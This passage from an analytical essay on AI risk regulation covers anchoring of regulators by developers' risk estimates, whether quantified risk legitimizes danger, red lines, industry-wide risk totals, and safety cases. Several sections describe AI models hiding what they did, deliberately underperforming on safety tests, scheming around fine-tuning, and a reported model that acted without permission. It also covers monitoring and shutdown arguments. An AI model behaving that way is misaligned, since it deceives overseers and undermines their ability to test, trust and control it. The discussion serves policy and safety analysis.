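A developer with a reason to understate the risk could exploit this. If it filed 1 in 100,000 and the regulator still gave both estimates equal weight, the result would be 1 in 2,000. An official might not dismiss such a low figure, because people don't reliably dismiss absurd anchors. Shepperd and colleagues cite an experiment in which suggesting that a whale was 900 metres or 0.2 metres long affected estimates of its length.

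### When following the number is reasonable

A regulator that moves its estimate from 1 in 40 to 1 in 200 after seeing the developer's number isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the developer has run tests that the regulator hasn't and knows its own safeguards better. Shepperd and colleagues give the example of a competent project leader who thinks a task will take 10 hours. A programmer who starts from that figure saves time and may well make a better estimate.

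How far the regulator should move depends on how accurate each estimate is. Suppose the errors in the two estimates are independent, equally likely to be too high or too low, and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The regulator should then weight each estimate in inverse proportion to the square of its spread. If both are accurate to within a factor of 10, they get equal weight and the combined estimate is 1 in 200. If the developer's estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3 and the regulator's only to within a factor of 10, the combined estimate is about 1 in 550. With the accuracies reversed, it is about 1 in 73.

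The regulator should also correct for any bias it expects. If it believes that developers' figures tend to be five times too low, it should treat 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 200 before combining the estimates. Equal weighting then gives about 1 in 89, so the system's estimated risk stays above the limit of 1 in 100.

When a regulator changes its estimate after seeing a developer's number, the change is bias to the extent that a random number would have caused it too. An official can check for this by asking what in the filing justifies the change. A test result that the regulator hadn't seen could justify a large one. If the regulator had already read all the developer's evidence when it made its own estimate of 1 in 40, the developer's figure adds only an interpretation of that evidence and deserves less weight.

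In real cases, anchoring bias is hard to separate from rational use of information. Researchers who examined court files found that judges' sentences followed prosecutors' requests, but Imhoff and Nickolaus caution that this may be rational, since a prosecutor's request, unlike a dice roll, can be informative. The experiments with random numbers therefore show that the bias exists, but not how much of a judge's or regulator's shift toward a suggested number it would explain.

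### Whether numbers make readers overconfident

Critics of numeric estimates also worry that readers will trust a number more than a verbal judgment based on the same evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people are strongly biased towards seeing quantified risks as more valid. Reminding officials that a figure has a weak basis may not be enough, since the lawyers who rolled dice were influenced by numbers they knew had no basis.

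In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested whether stating probabilities as numbers makes national security officials more willing to act. They recruited 208 students at the National War College and 199 at Air University, most of them senior American military officers, along with 1,458 members of the public online. Participants read fictional proposals, such as a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. One randomly chosen group read the chances in words and the other read them as percentages. For example, the hostages were either "likely" to be at the site or had a 65% chance of being there. Everyone then used a seven-point scale to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

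Participants were generally less willing to act when they read numbers instead of words. At Air University, officials who read percentages supported the raid less than those who read words (an average of 4.52 versus 5.33) and supported waiting more (4.11 versus 3.14). Online, numbers lowered support for acting by 0.45 points on average. The War College officials' support was only 0.10 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Numbers also didn't exaggerate people's reactions by making promising plans look better and poor ones look worse.

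These results count against the fear that numbers give officials false confidence, but they don't settle the question for AI. The hostage scenario used chances between 35% and 80% for its main uncertainties, and a figure of 1 in 1,000 might reassure people in a way that 65% does not. Every reader also saw a warning that the estimates were subjective and rested on incomplete information, and a developer might not volunteer such a warning. Caution in this experiment meant holding back from a dangerous operation, whereas an AI regulator that waited for more information might delay either a risky launch or an order to shut down a system already in use. Friedman and colleagues say that their findings don't directly apply outside national security.

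The study also did not test for anchoring. It gave both groups roughly the same probability in different forms and did not compare their answers with answers given without an estimate.

### From the laboratory to an agency

Participants in these experiments mostly worked alone and answered quickly from short texts. An agency would have specialist staff, weeks or months, and estimates from other sources. The best evidence that such conditions matter is a field experiment by Magne Jørgensen, one of the researchers behind the workshop study, and Stein Grimstad. They paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the work involved in the same five software projects. Some companies received misleading information, such as a client's unrealistic hopes for a low cost. The effects were much smaller than in laboratory studies, and Aranda (2011) notes in a review of the experiment, *The Impact of Irrelevant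 and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, that most were not statistically significant. With only 46 companies, the researchers could have missed modest effects.

How officials encounter the number may also matter. Most courtroom experiments first asked participants whether the demand was too high or too low, and Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that the effect can disappear without this question. An agency that gave its staff a form asking "Is the developer's figure too low?" would be repeating that procedure, so it would do better to ask them for their own estimate.

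Other differences could make regulators more easily swayed than software estimators. Software companies eventually learn what a project cost and can improve their estimates, whereas a regulator estimating rare catastrophes gets almost no feedback. Regulators also deal with the same few AI developers year after year. *Software development estimation biases* (Aranda, 2012) discusses experiments with 374 software developers, in which irrelevant information had more influence on people who put more emphasis on relationships and social context. Because this finding is about personality, it is only a hint that close contact with a company would make officials more suggestible.

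### Estimating before reading the filing

The most direct precaution is for the regulator to record its own estimate first. The developer would submit its test results and a description of its safeguards, with its estimate in a sealed annex. Officials would study the evidence, write down their own estimate, say 1 in 40, and only then open the annex. If they later settled on 1 in 200, the change would be on record and the agency could require them to explain it.

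Having officials record their own estimate before reading the developer's filing makes the filing's influence visible, but it creates a second anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently anchored on the first few steps of their own arithmetic. An official who has committed to 1 in 40 might likewise move too little when the filing's annex contains a good argument for a lower figure.

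Putting a judgment into numbers can also make it worse. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked War College officials and members of the public about foreign affairs, including whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others in one of seven phrases. The officials' errors, measured by the average squared gap between estimate and outcome, were 14% larger with percentages, mainly because people who used numbers were overconfident. Among the more accurate half of the participants, the format made no significant difference. Training could probably reduce the problem. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a study of 1,894 national security officials in which two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

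Keeping the number sealed may be harder than making the estimate. If a developer announces its figure at a product launch, or if the regulator published last year's filing under a disclosure rule, officials will already know roughly what the annex contains. They can still list reasons why the figure might be too low, a technique psychologists call considering the opposite. Shepperd and colleagues report that this weakens anchoring but doesn't eliminate it.

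### Several estimates at once

A regulator could instead receive the developer's figure together with others, for example from an outside auditor and its own staff. Imhoff and Nickolaus tested a sentencing version of this by giving 475 law students the file of a manslaughter case. The prosecution demanded either 8 years and 9 months or 12 years and 9 months, and the defence either 2 years and 3 months or 6 years and 3 months. Both demands influenced the students' sentences, and it didn't matter which came first.

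The results fitted best with some students following the prosecution and others the defence, rather than all of them splitting the difference. If officials behave the same way, one may still anchor on the developer's 1 in 1,000 while a colleague anchors on the auditor's figure. An average across a panel would then be more balanced than any one member's judgment. A less encouraging analysis of legal studies, quoted in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, concludes that a counter-demand helps somewhat but doesn't substantially weaken the effect of the opening one. Given this disagreement, a regulator has good reason to make sure the developer's number doesn't come first.

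Governments have made decisions using conflicting estimates. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director thought there was a 60% chance that he was in the compound, while other analysts said 40%. President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". Those estimates were close together, but estimates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,000 differ by a factor of 25, and a compromise of 1 in 200 could be a figure that nobody involved believes.

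Collecting several estimates helps only if the people making them haven't seen one another's. An auditor who has read the developer's filing may anchor on its number, and the regulator would then be counting the developer's opinion twice.

### Filings without a number

A developer that left the number out would still influence the regulator, because a filing that calls the risk "remote" also gives officials a starting point, though a vaguer one. The wording affected decisions in the hostage scenario, where the Air University officials who read estimates in words were more willing to approve the raid than those who read percentages.

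The phrasing of a question can have a similar effect. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked some software professionals how much effort a piece of work required and others how much they could complete in a given number of hours. The second question led to much lower estimates of effort for the same work, and the researchers' later studies suggested this was a kind of anchoring. Legal limits can also act as anchors. Englich cites experiments in which a cap on damages led mock jurors to award more. A law that blocked systems above 1 in 10,000 per year would therefore give officials a number to start from even if developers filed none.

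A filing can also influence officials by leaving a danger out. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may grossly underestimate a risk when some of the dangers don't come to mind. If a developer writes at length about cyberattacks and never mentions loss of control, officials may not estimate the risk of losing control. A regulator could guard against both omissions and low numbers by keeping the developer's conclusions sealed until it has made its own list of dangers and recorded its own estimates.

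## Whether stating a risk helps to make it acceptable

Some critics would object to the example filing even if its number didn't sway officials, because they think the filing changes what the officials are deciding. A regulator that receives an estimate of 1 in 1,000 per year will ask whether that is low enough, and may never ask whether a company has any right to impose a risk of mass death on people who haven't agreed to it. If the system goes ahead, the estimate stays in a government file, and the company can say that the authorities knew about the risk and allowed it. An accurate estimate could make a danger look legitimate just as well as a poor one.

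### Risks, hazards and reassuring plans

The political theorist Langdon Winner made this argument before modern AI, in *The Whale and the Reactor*, by contrasting the words "risk" and "hazard". People often choose to take risks, as investors and gamblers do, because they hope to gain from them, whereas they try to avoid or remove hazards. Calling something a risk therefore suggests that it brings a benefit and that the people in danger share in that benefit. Winner gives the example of a deep pit beside a path that children take to school. Reasonable people would tell the owner to fill or fence it. If they treated the pit as a risk, they would first want to know how many children were likely to fall in and whether a fence was worth the money.

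Once a risk has been quantified, people who defend taking it can also compare it with familiar risks. Winner quotes a Mobil Oil advertisement pointing out that lawn mowers, vacuum cleaners, bathtubs and stairs caused almost a million accidents a year. The advertisement went on to call for more companies willing to take business risks, especially in energy.

Winner's evidence is examples like these and the way people ordinarily use the word "risk". It shows that talk of risk can favor whoever is causing the danger, but not how often that happens. He made an exception for technologies whose effects are very uncertain, and thought "risk" was the right word for the chance of a lethal microbe escaping from a genetics laboratory. AI catastrophe, which has never happened, seems to fit this exception.

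But he feared that regulators in genetics might adopt a rule that anything without a substantial, quantifiable risk should go ahead quickly, and that nobody would discuss whether people should direct the evolution of their own species. A trigger that cleared every AI system with an estimated risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 per year would be a rule of that kind.

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2001) studied how organisations make danger look normal through plans they could never carry out, which he calls "fantasy documents". They include plans to deliver mail after a nuclear war and to evacuate Long Island after a reactor accident. Oil companies had a plan for cleaning up a huge spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound, although nobody had dealt with one that size there. The plan was mostly guesswork based on smaller spills, and most of those cleanups had failed.

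A developer's filing could contain the same kind of guesswork. If it gives attackers a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, based on tests of a weaker model, the developer is extrapolating as the oil companies did. However, the plans Clarke describes promised control, whereas a developer that estimates the risk at 1 in 1,000 admits that its control could fail. Clarke wants organisations to declare their limits frankly, so his argument counts more against confident filings than against filing estimates at all. A wide range with an honest account of what the developer doesn't know would be close to what he asks for.

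### Consent and fairness

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from the idea that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what can override that right. The right can't be absolute, because every driver slightly raises other people's chance of dying in an accident. If each of those people had to consent, any one of them could veto all driving.

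A rule at the other extreme allows any risk whose total benefits outweigh it. Hansson rejects this too, because it lets a company endanger some people to benefit others. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this rule when it weighs benefits against catastrophic risk. Hansson proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

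A regulator can't tell from an estimate of "1 in 1,000" whether an AI system passes Hansson's test, because the test depends on who is likely to die and who is likely to profit. For example, a farmer who has never used the developer's product could die in a pandemic that the product helped someone start.

Hansson illustrates the problem with a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbors a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 with the repairman and 10 with the release. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person.

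He also doubts that expected deaths should settle decisions about rare disasters, and one of his examples happens to match the example filing. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people is 0.05 expected deaths, half as many as a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person. In road safety, choosing the option with fewer expected deaths reliably saves lives because there are so many accidents that luck averages out, which it can't do over a single rare event. A regulator could therefore accept the developer's figure and still have no compelling reason to prefer the system to an alternative with more expected deaths but no chance of a catastrophe.

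Consent is also a reason to publish the estimate. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) discusses proposals to legitimize the risks of new technology by borrowing informed consent from medicine. A patient deciding on an operation wants to know the odds of dying, and people who live with an AI system's risks can't give informed consent if the developer withholds its estimate. Publishing it would inform them, but someone would still have to ask whether they accept the risk.

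### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that no legislature or international body has settled how much risk from AI is acceptable, so AI companies and AI safety groups have begun setting limits for everyone else. They say these groups use talk of an arms race with China to justify weak limits. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and their main concern is military AI.

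Khlaaf and West want AI systems to meet the kind of numeric risk thresholds that nuclear and military engineers already use. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the expert's job ends with quantifying the risk, and society decides how much of it to accept. On this view, a developer could file an estimate without claiming any authority over the decision. Starr thought that in an autocracy, expected harm determines the outcome almost automatically. Using an estimate as a trigger is somewhat similar, although a legislature that set the trigger would at least have debated it once.

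Winner mentions the same engineer as a warning, describing Starr as an advocate of nuclear power who was well advised to make "risk" the central theme of his case. Khlaaf and West quote a proposal by Starr that shows what Winner was worried about. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of 1 death per 10,000 people per year, because people normally accept about that much risk in everyday life. He also proposed a much lower target for designers.

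Comparing the example filing with everyday risks can make a possible disaster look trivial. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 50 deaths, spread evenly over a country of 340 million people, gives each person a yearly chance of dying of about 1 in 6.8 billion, which is 680,000 times lower than Starr's upper limit. This calculation assumes that an incident kills exactly 50 people, but the filing also covers worse incidents. It also converts the chance of many people dying together into a tiny chance of death for each person. Safety engineers measure these separately, as societal risk and individual risk, and a regulator that looked only at individual risk would overlook the disaster. The fact that people put up with a level of risk also does not show that it is acceptable, a distinction that Hansson draws too.

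Limits that companies set for themselves may not last. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when their models require caution, then moved them under competitive pressure.

### Red lines

A government can forbid some things outright instead of deciding how much risk to tolerate. Jackson and colleagues link these "red lines" to the international bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the view that some risks are too bad to manage and call for prohibition. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaigns for clear and verifiable limits of this kind on AI. The European Union's AI Act already bans some AI systems as an "unacceptable risk".

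A red line is easiest to enforce when it forbids an object or an act that inspectors can look for. An inspector who finds a stockpile of nerve gas doesn't need to estimate the chance that anyone will use it. Almost any capable AI system has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so a ban on everything that might contribute to one would forbid almost all such systems. It would fail for the same reason as an absolute right not to face risk.

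The law therefore has to name something narrower, such as a model that gives people "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues point out that this phrase is too vague to enforce consistently, which is one reason some researchers want to define red lines with probabilities. But then someone would again have to decide how low a probability is low enough. Jackson and colleagues also describe a proposal in which developers would give firm guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events and estimate probabilities for the rest.

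Prohibitions are also harder to apply to something that already exists. A review in The New Atlantis quotes Winner's view that nobody should have built the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant at its site on the California coast, whatever the calculations of risk and benefit showed. The reviewer was inclined to agree but couldn't tell what Winner wanted anyone to do about it. If a government set a red line that AI systems already in use had crossed, it would have to say whether their developers must withdraw them.

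### Adding up tolerable risks

A regulator that approves systems one at a time can end up allowing a total risk that it would have refused. Suppose ten developers each file an estimate of 1 in 1,000 per year, and the regulator finds each one tolerable. Over ten years that makes 100 developer-years. If the risks are independent and stay constant, the chance of at least one incident is:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

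To keep the ten-year total to 1%, the regulator would have to limit each of the ten developers to a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per year. If ten more companies entered the market, the limit would have to fall to about 1 in 20,000. A fixed limit per developer therefore allows more total risk as the industry grows.

The risks may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and could share a flaw. In the extreme case where all ten systems fail in the same year or not at all, the chance of any incident over the decade is only about 1%, but ten incidents would then happen at once. The expected number of incidents is the same whether or not the risks are independent.

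Critics can fairly object that a threshold applied to each developer separately lets the total risk grow with the number of developers. This objection doesn't justify leaving out the numbers, because a regulator can't add up ten filings that each call the risk "remote". With numbers, the regulator could set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the developers.

### How critics used the numbers in autumn 2026

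In autumn 2026 several writers used risk estimates from people inside AI companies to attack those companies, which counts against the claim that stating a risk makes it look acceptable. An opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%. It used the figure to argue that Anthropic should not sell shares to the public until Congress had set up a licensing system. It also complained that the public bears the risk "without ever having been asked", so the estimate was used here to raise the question of consent, which it was supposed to push aside.

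The news outlet Zeteo quoted Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Zeteo accused people like him of nihilism for continuing to build something they thought might cause extinction. The Business Times headline came from an earlier estimate by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had given a 10–20% chance that advanced AI could end humanity within 30 years. The headline used only the 20% figure and left out the time frame.

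These figures are not comparable with one another or with the example filing. Amodei's figure, as quoted, has no time period or defined harm. Hubinger and Hinton estimated the risk of extinction over different periods, and none of the three figures is specific to one developer's system.

After Politico reported details of Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026, critics attacked its threshold for halting a model, which was more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Zeteo took this to mean that a model should be allowed to kill up to 50 people at a time. That reading goes too far, because limiting when the government can halt a model does not make smaller harms legal.

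Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) makes a better criticism. Under the bill, the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one whose dangers did not involve biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from the developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, nevertheless called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

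Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill's wording mirrors California laws including SB 53. In SB 53, the 50-death figure helps define which risks developers must assess and report on. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would lose the power to act on anything below that figure, which comes much closer to permitting those smaller risks. A probability limit used as a trigger would work in the same way.

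All of this is weak evidence about public opinion. Opinion writers pick figures that suit their argument, and a survey might find that most people reacted differently. The estimates were also very high, so people alarmed by 25% might be reassured by 1 in 1,000. The hostage-raid experiment by Friedman and colleagues doesn't answer the question, because the researchers didn't ask whether anyone had the right to order the raid. A direct test would show random groups of the public the same filing with a number, with a word such as "remote", or with neither, and ask them whether the company was entitled to go ahead.

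A company may benefit from its warnings even if it is criticized. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes says calls for caution help the largest AI companies present themselves as the safest choice for investors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, fears that so much talk of danger uses up the political will to act on it. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says such talk draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. They were discussing warnings in general, but a published estimate could have the same effects.

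Disclosure may also protect a company in court. Common Dreams describes a draft share prospectus in which Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders who bought after reading this might find it harder to sue. The article points out that the warning doesn't help the rest of the public. A developer that filed an estimate under a numeric mandate could similarly argue that the regulator knew the odds and didn't object.

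### Estimating a risk without approving it

Defenders of a mandate reply that estimating a risk is different from accepting it. A regulator can read "1 in 1,000" and conclude that the system must not run. Even a decision to let it run need not mean full approval. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. A tolerable risk is one that society is willing to live with for some benefit, as long as the operator controls it and keeps reducing it where reasonably practicable. Calling a risk tolerable doesn't imply that everyone in danger has agreed to it. But people near a plant face the same danger whichever word the regulator uses, so the distinction matters only if the regulator makes the operator control and reduce the risk.

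Defenders also point out that a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a mass-casualty incident has that chance whether or not anyone publishes the estimate. A company that calls its risk "acceptable" makes a stronger claim that the risk should be approved than one that files a number and leaves the judgment to the regulator. This is a good answer to anyone who would drop the number but keep the other rules. It doesn't answer Winner, who wanted people to describe many dangers as hazards and act on them, or campaigners who would ban some AI systems altogether.

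The objection still applies to treating a low estimate as enough for permission. Under a trigger set at 1 in 10,000, a system with an estimate just below the limit could go ahead without anyone asking who bears the risk, who benefits, or how many similar systems are already running. Disclosure and advisory use allow these questions but don't require anyone to ask them.

A law requiring estimates could state that filing one confers no approval and gives the developer no defense in court. It could require the regulator to explain in writing why people who gain little from a system should bear its risks, and it could count each developer's estimate toward a risk limit for the whole industry. It could also list systems that are prohibited however low the developer's estimate is.

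## Whether numbers displace reasoned safety arguments

In 1971 Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, warned that numerical evidence tends to dwarf other evidence. His article "Trial by Mathematics" was partly a reply to Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who wanted jurors to use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. In their example, a man had quarreled with his girlfriend the night before someone stabbed her, and the knife had a palm print like his, of a type found in about one person in 1,000. A juror who had put the chance of his guilt at 25% before considering the print would have to raise it to 99.7%.

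Tribe objected that this calculation leaves out the possibility that someone framed the man. Suppose that, if he is innocent, there is a 1 in 50 chance that the killer planted a knife with his print on it. The probability of guilt then falls to about 94%, and innocence is 20 times more likely than the first calculation implied. Nobody has good statistics on how often murderers frame other people, so a juror using the formula would probably skip the question.

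Tribe did not test his argument experimentally. David Kaye and Jonathan Koehler's 1991 review of experiments with mock jurors found that people usually gave statistical evidence less weight than Bayes' theorem prescribes. This counts against the idea that numbers overwhelm everyone who reads them. But jurors don't have to produce the numbers, as an AI developer would.

Requiring numeric estimates could displace reasoned argument in three ways. The calculation might take time that analysts would otherwise spend on tests and safety cases. Reviewers might look at the total and skim the reasoning behind it. And a hazard that nobody can quantify might drop out of the assessment, as the possibility of a frame-up did. This last problem is the most serious, because hiring more analysts or reading the filing more carefully would not put the missing hazard back into the total.

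### A hazard that counts as zero

Suppose the developer behind the example filing reaches 1 in 1,000 by adding three yearly risks: 0.04% for biological attacks, 0.03% for cyberattacks and 0.03% for accidents at power plants or hospitals that use the system. Its engineers also worry that the model might behave deceptively, for example by hiding what it has done or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. They have seen signs of this but have no defensible way to turn them into a yearly probability of mass death, so they leave that line blank. The total is still 0.1%, just as it would be if they had proved that deception posed no risk.

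If the law blocked systems with a risk above 0.2%, this system would pass with its filed total of 0.1%. But if deception added 0.15%, the true total would be 0.25% and the regulator should have blocked it. Leaving the deception estimate blank also affects how the developer spends its money. A safeguard that halves the risk of biological attacks lowers the filed total by 0.02 percentage points, while research that halves the risk from deception doesn't lower it at all.

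Deception could also make the other three figures wrong. Suppose the developer puts those three risks at 0.1% in total, but there is a 10% chance that the model hid its abilities during testing, in which case the risks are ten times higher. Their expected total is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.19%, before counting any harm that deception causes directly.

Developers already have to deal with deception. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cited these test results as its reasons, not an estimated probability of catastrophe. They were enough to stop the release, though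 they would have added nothing to the total in the example filing.

A regulator could require developers to list every hazard they can't quantify, with the evidence for it, and to label their total risk estimate as incomplete. The regulator could then work out how large the missing risk would have to be to change the decision. For example, if the limit is 0.2% and the quantified hazards total 0.1%, a developer that can't quantify the risk from deception would have to argue that it adds less than 0.1%. This still requires judging likelihood, but it is less demanding than a full estimate.

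This works only for hazards that someone has thought of, and Jackson and colleagues point out that language models can fail in ways that hide their errors. They describe a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI in which assessors systematically examine a system's abilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessors trace paths forward from each feature to possible harms, and backward from the harms to their causes. Such a search could add hazards to the list even if nobody could then estimate them.

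### Why aviation software has no failure probability

Aviation engineers estimate how often hardware will fail, but they deliberately leave software failures out of their probability calculations. For software, they follow DO-178C, a standard that regulators in the United States and Europe accept. They first decide how bad a failure would be. Software that could cause a crash if it failed is Level A, and its developers have to meet 71 objectives for planning, reviewing and testing it. Software whose failure would have minor effects is Level D, which has 26 objectives. DO-178C states that these levels do not imply a failure rate and that engineers can't use them as one.

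Software fails when a particular input exposes a mistake in its design, not because it wears out like a pump. Under the same conditions, it will usually fail in the same way again. Its failure rate therefore depends on how many mistakes remain and how often inputs expose them, and nobody knows either. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers can't run software for long enough to measure the extremely low failure rates that aviation requires.

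The safety calculation includes no number for software, but software still has to meet demanding requirements. Regulators could treat deception by AI models the same way, requiring more work when the possible consequences are worse. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that frontier AI has no comparable standard, so each developer must decide how much safety work is enough.

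Critics of the aviation approach say that following a process is only indirect evidence of safety. A committee of the US National Research Council made this point in 2007 and recommended that developers of critical software use evidence to argue explicitly that their product is dependable. The computer scientist John Rushby has observed that certified aircraft software has a very good record, but that it is hard to say which of the required practices are responsible for it. AI developers don't have a comparable record to rely on.

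The approach also depends on judging the consequences correctly. Boeing's engineers underestimated what could happen if a flight-control function on the 737 MAX activated when it shouldn't. The software worked as specified, but two crashes killed 346 people. An AI developer that underestimated the harm deception could do would likewise do too little to prevent it.

### Measuring confidence in a safety case

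Barrett and colleagues tried putting numbers on a safety case itself, using Assurance 2.0, a method Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound. They then look for "defeaters", doubts that could undermine it, and decide whether any that remain are small enough to accept. Analysts can also calculate the probability that the main claim is true.

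The probability attached to a safety claim measures confidence in that claim and is not a risk estimate. Barrett and colleagues compare it to trust in a weather forecaster. If a forecaster's predictions of sunny days have been right 19 times out of 20, listeners can be 95% confident in the next one. Similarly, 95% confidence that a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" means a 5% chance that the claim is wrong, not a 5% chance of catastrophe.

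The safety case came from a published template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm through cyberattacks. One part covers attacks of a kind nobody has seen before. A developer can't test a model's ability to carry out such attacks, so the template relies on monitoring after release. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part into a claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They supported it with three smaller claims, and for illustration they invented a probability for each claim and for the assumption linking it to its evidence:

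| Claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of the linking assumption | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh probability, 0.8, covered the assumption that each step would follow the last without delay. Multiplying 0.48, 0.81, 0.56 and 0.8 gives an overall confidence of about 0.17. A more cautious method subtracts each of the seven probabilities from 1, adds up the differences, and subtracts the total from 1. The differences total 1.5, so the result is -0.5, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to 0.

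The confidence of 0.17 doesn't describe any real system, because the inputs were invented. The more important finding is that each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3% to reach 95% confidence in this one small part. An argument with 50 such elements would need about 99.9% for each. Barrett and colleagues think such figures would be very hard to justify, especially for forecasts such as whether executives would shut down their own product. The requirement might be easier to meet if several different arguments supported the same claim, since the others could still support it if one failed.

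Both methods also penalize thoroughness. Suppose a team has 95% confidence in its safety case and then notices an assumption it had overlooked. If it is 99% sure of that assumption, its confidence falls to 94%, while a team that never noticed would still report 95%. A regulator that ranked safety cases by this number would discourage careful reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts adjust the result by hand to compensate, but the number then depends on the analysts' discretion.

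Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to produce the inputs. They lacked the access and time to consult human experts, so they had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, simulate experts in 40 roles. The copies gave probabilities, then received a summary of the group's answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than those from Metaculus, a site where people post forecasts.

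The panel then judged eight defeaters for the cyberattack template. It gave seven of them a 62–73% chance of being valid, but gave only 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning (further training). The 19% is the chance that one doubt about a safety case is justified, so a developer can't use it to fill the blank line for deception in the example filing, which is for the yearly chance that deception kills more than 50 people. The panel gave similar answers each time Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise, but the answers could still be wrong, because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

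Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, 13 of whom had a negative view of quantified confidence and only one a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number.

The exercise was more useful for deciding what to work on next. In the invented example, one doubt was that past attacks had gone undetected for many weeks, and another was that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Refuting the first would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the second would raise it to 0.20. Barrett and colleagues combined these gains with guesses about how likely each doubt was to be valid and how much effort it would take to investigate. Undetected attacks ranked first, although the guesses affected the ranking much more than the gains did.

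Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers can help compare versions of an argument but shouldn't be used to reach an absolute verdict. Part of the benefit came from writing the argument out in steps, which exposed assumptions such as the one about delays. A team could do that without any probabilities. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives a diagram that shows the quality of the evidence and argument and the level of expert agreement alongside the confidence figure. That would make it harder for a reviewer to look only at the figure.

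### When safety cases become paperwork

Displacing safety cases would do less harm if they were already poor, and some specialists in safety assurance think those for frontier AI are. Engineers in that field have used safety cases for decades, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of safety cases for frontier AI. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. In frontier AI, safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash during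 testing. For an AI model, those decisions would include what to leave out of its training data and whether to use a design that makes its reasoning harder to read.

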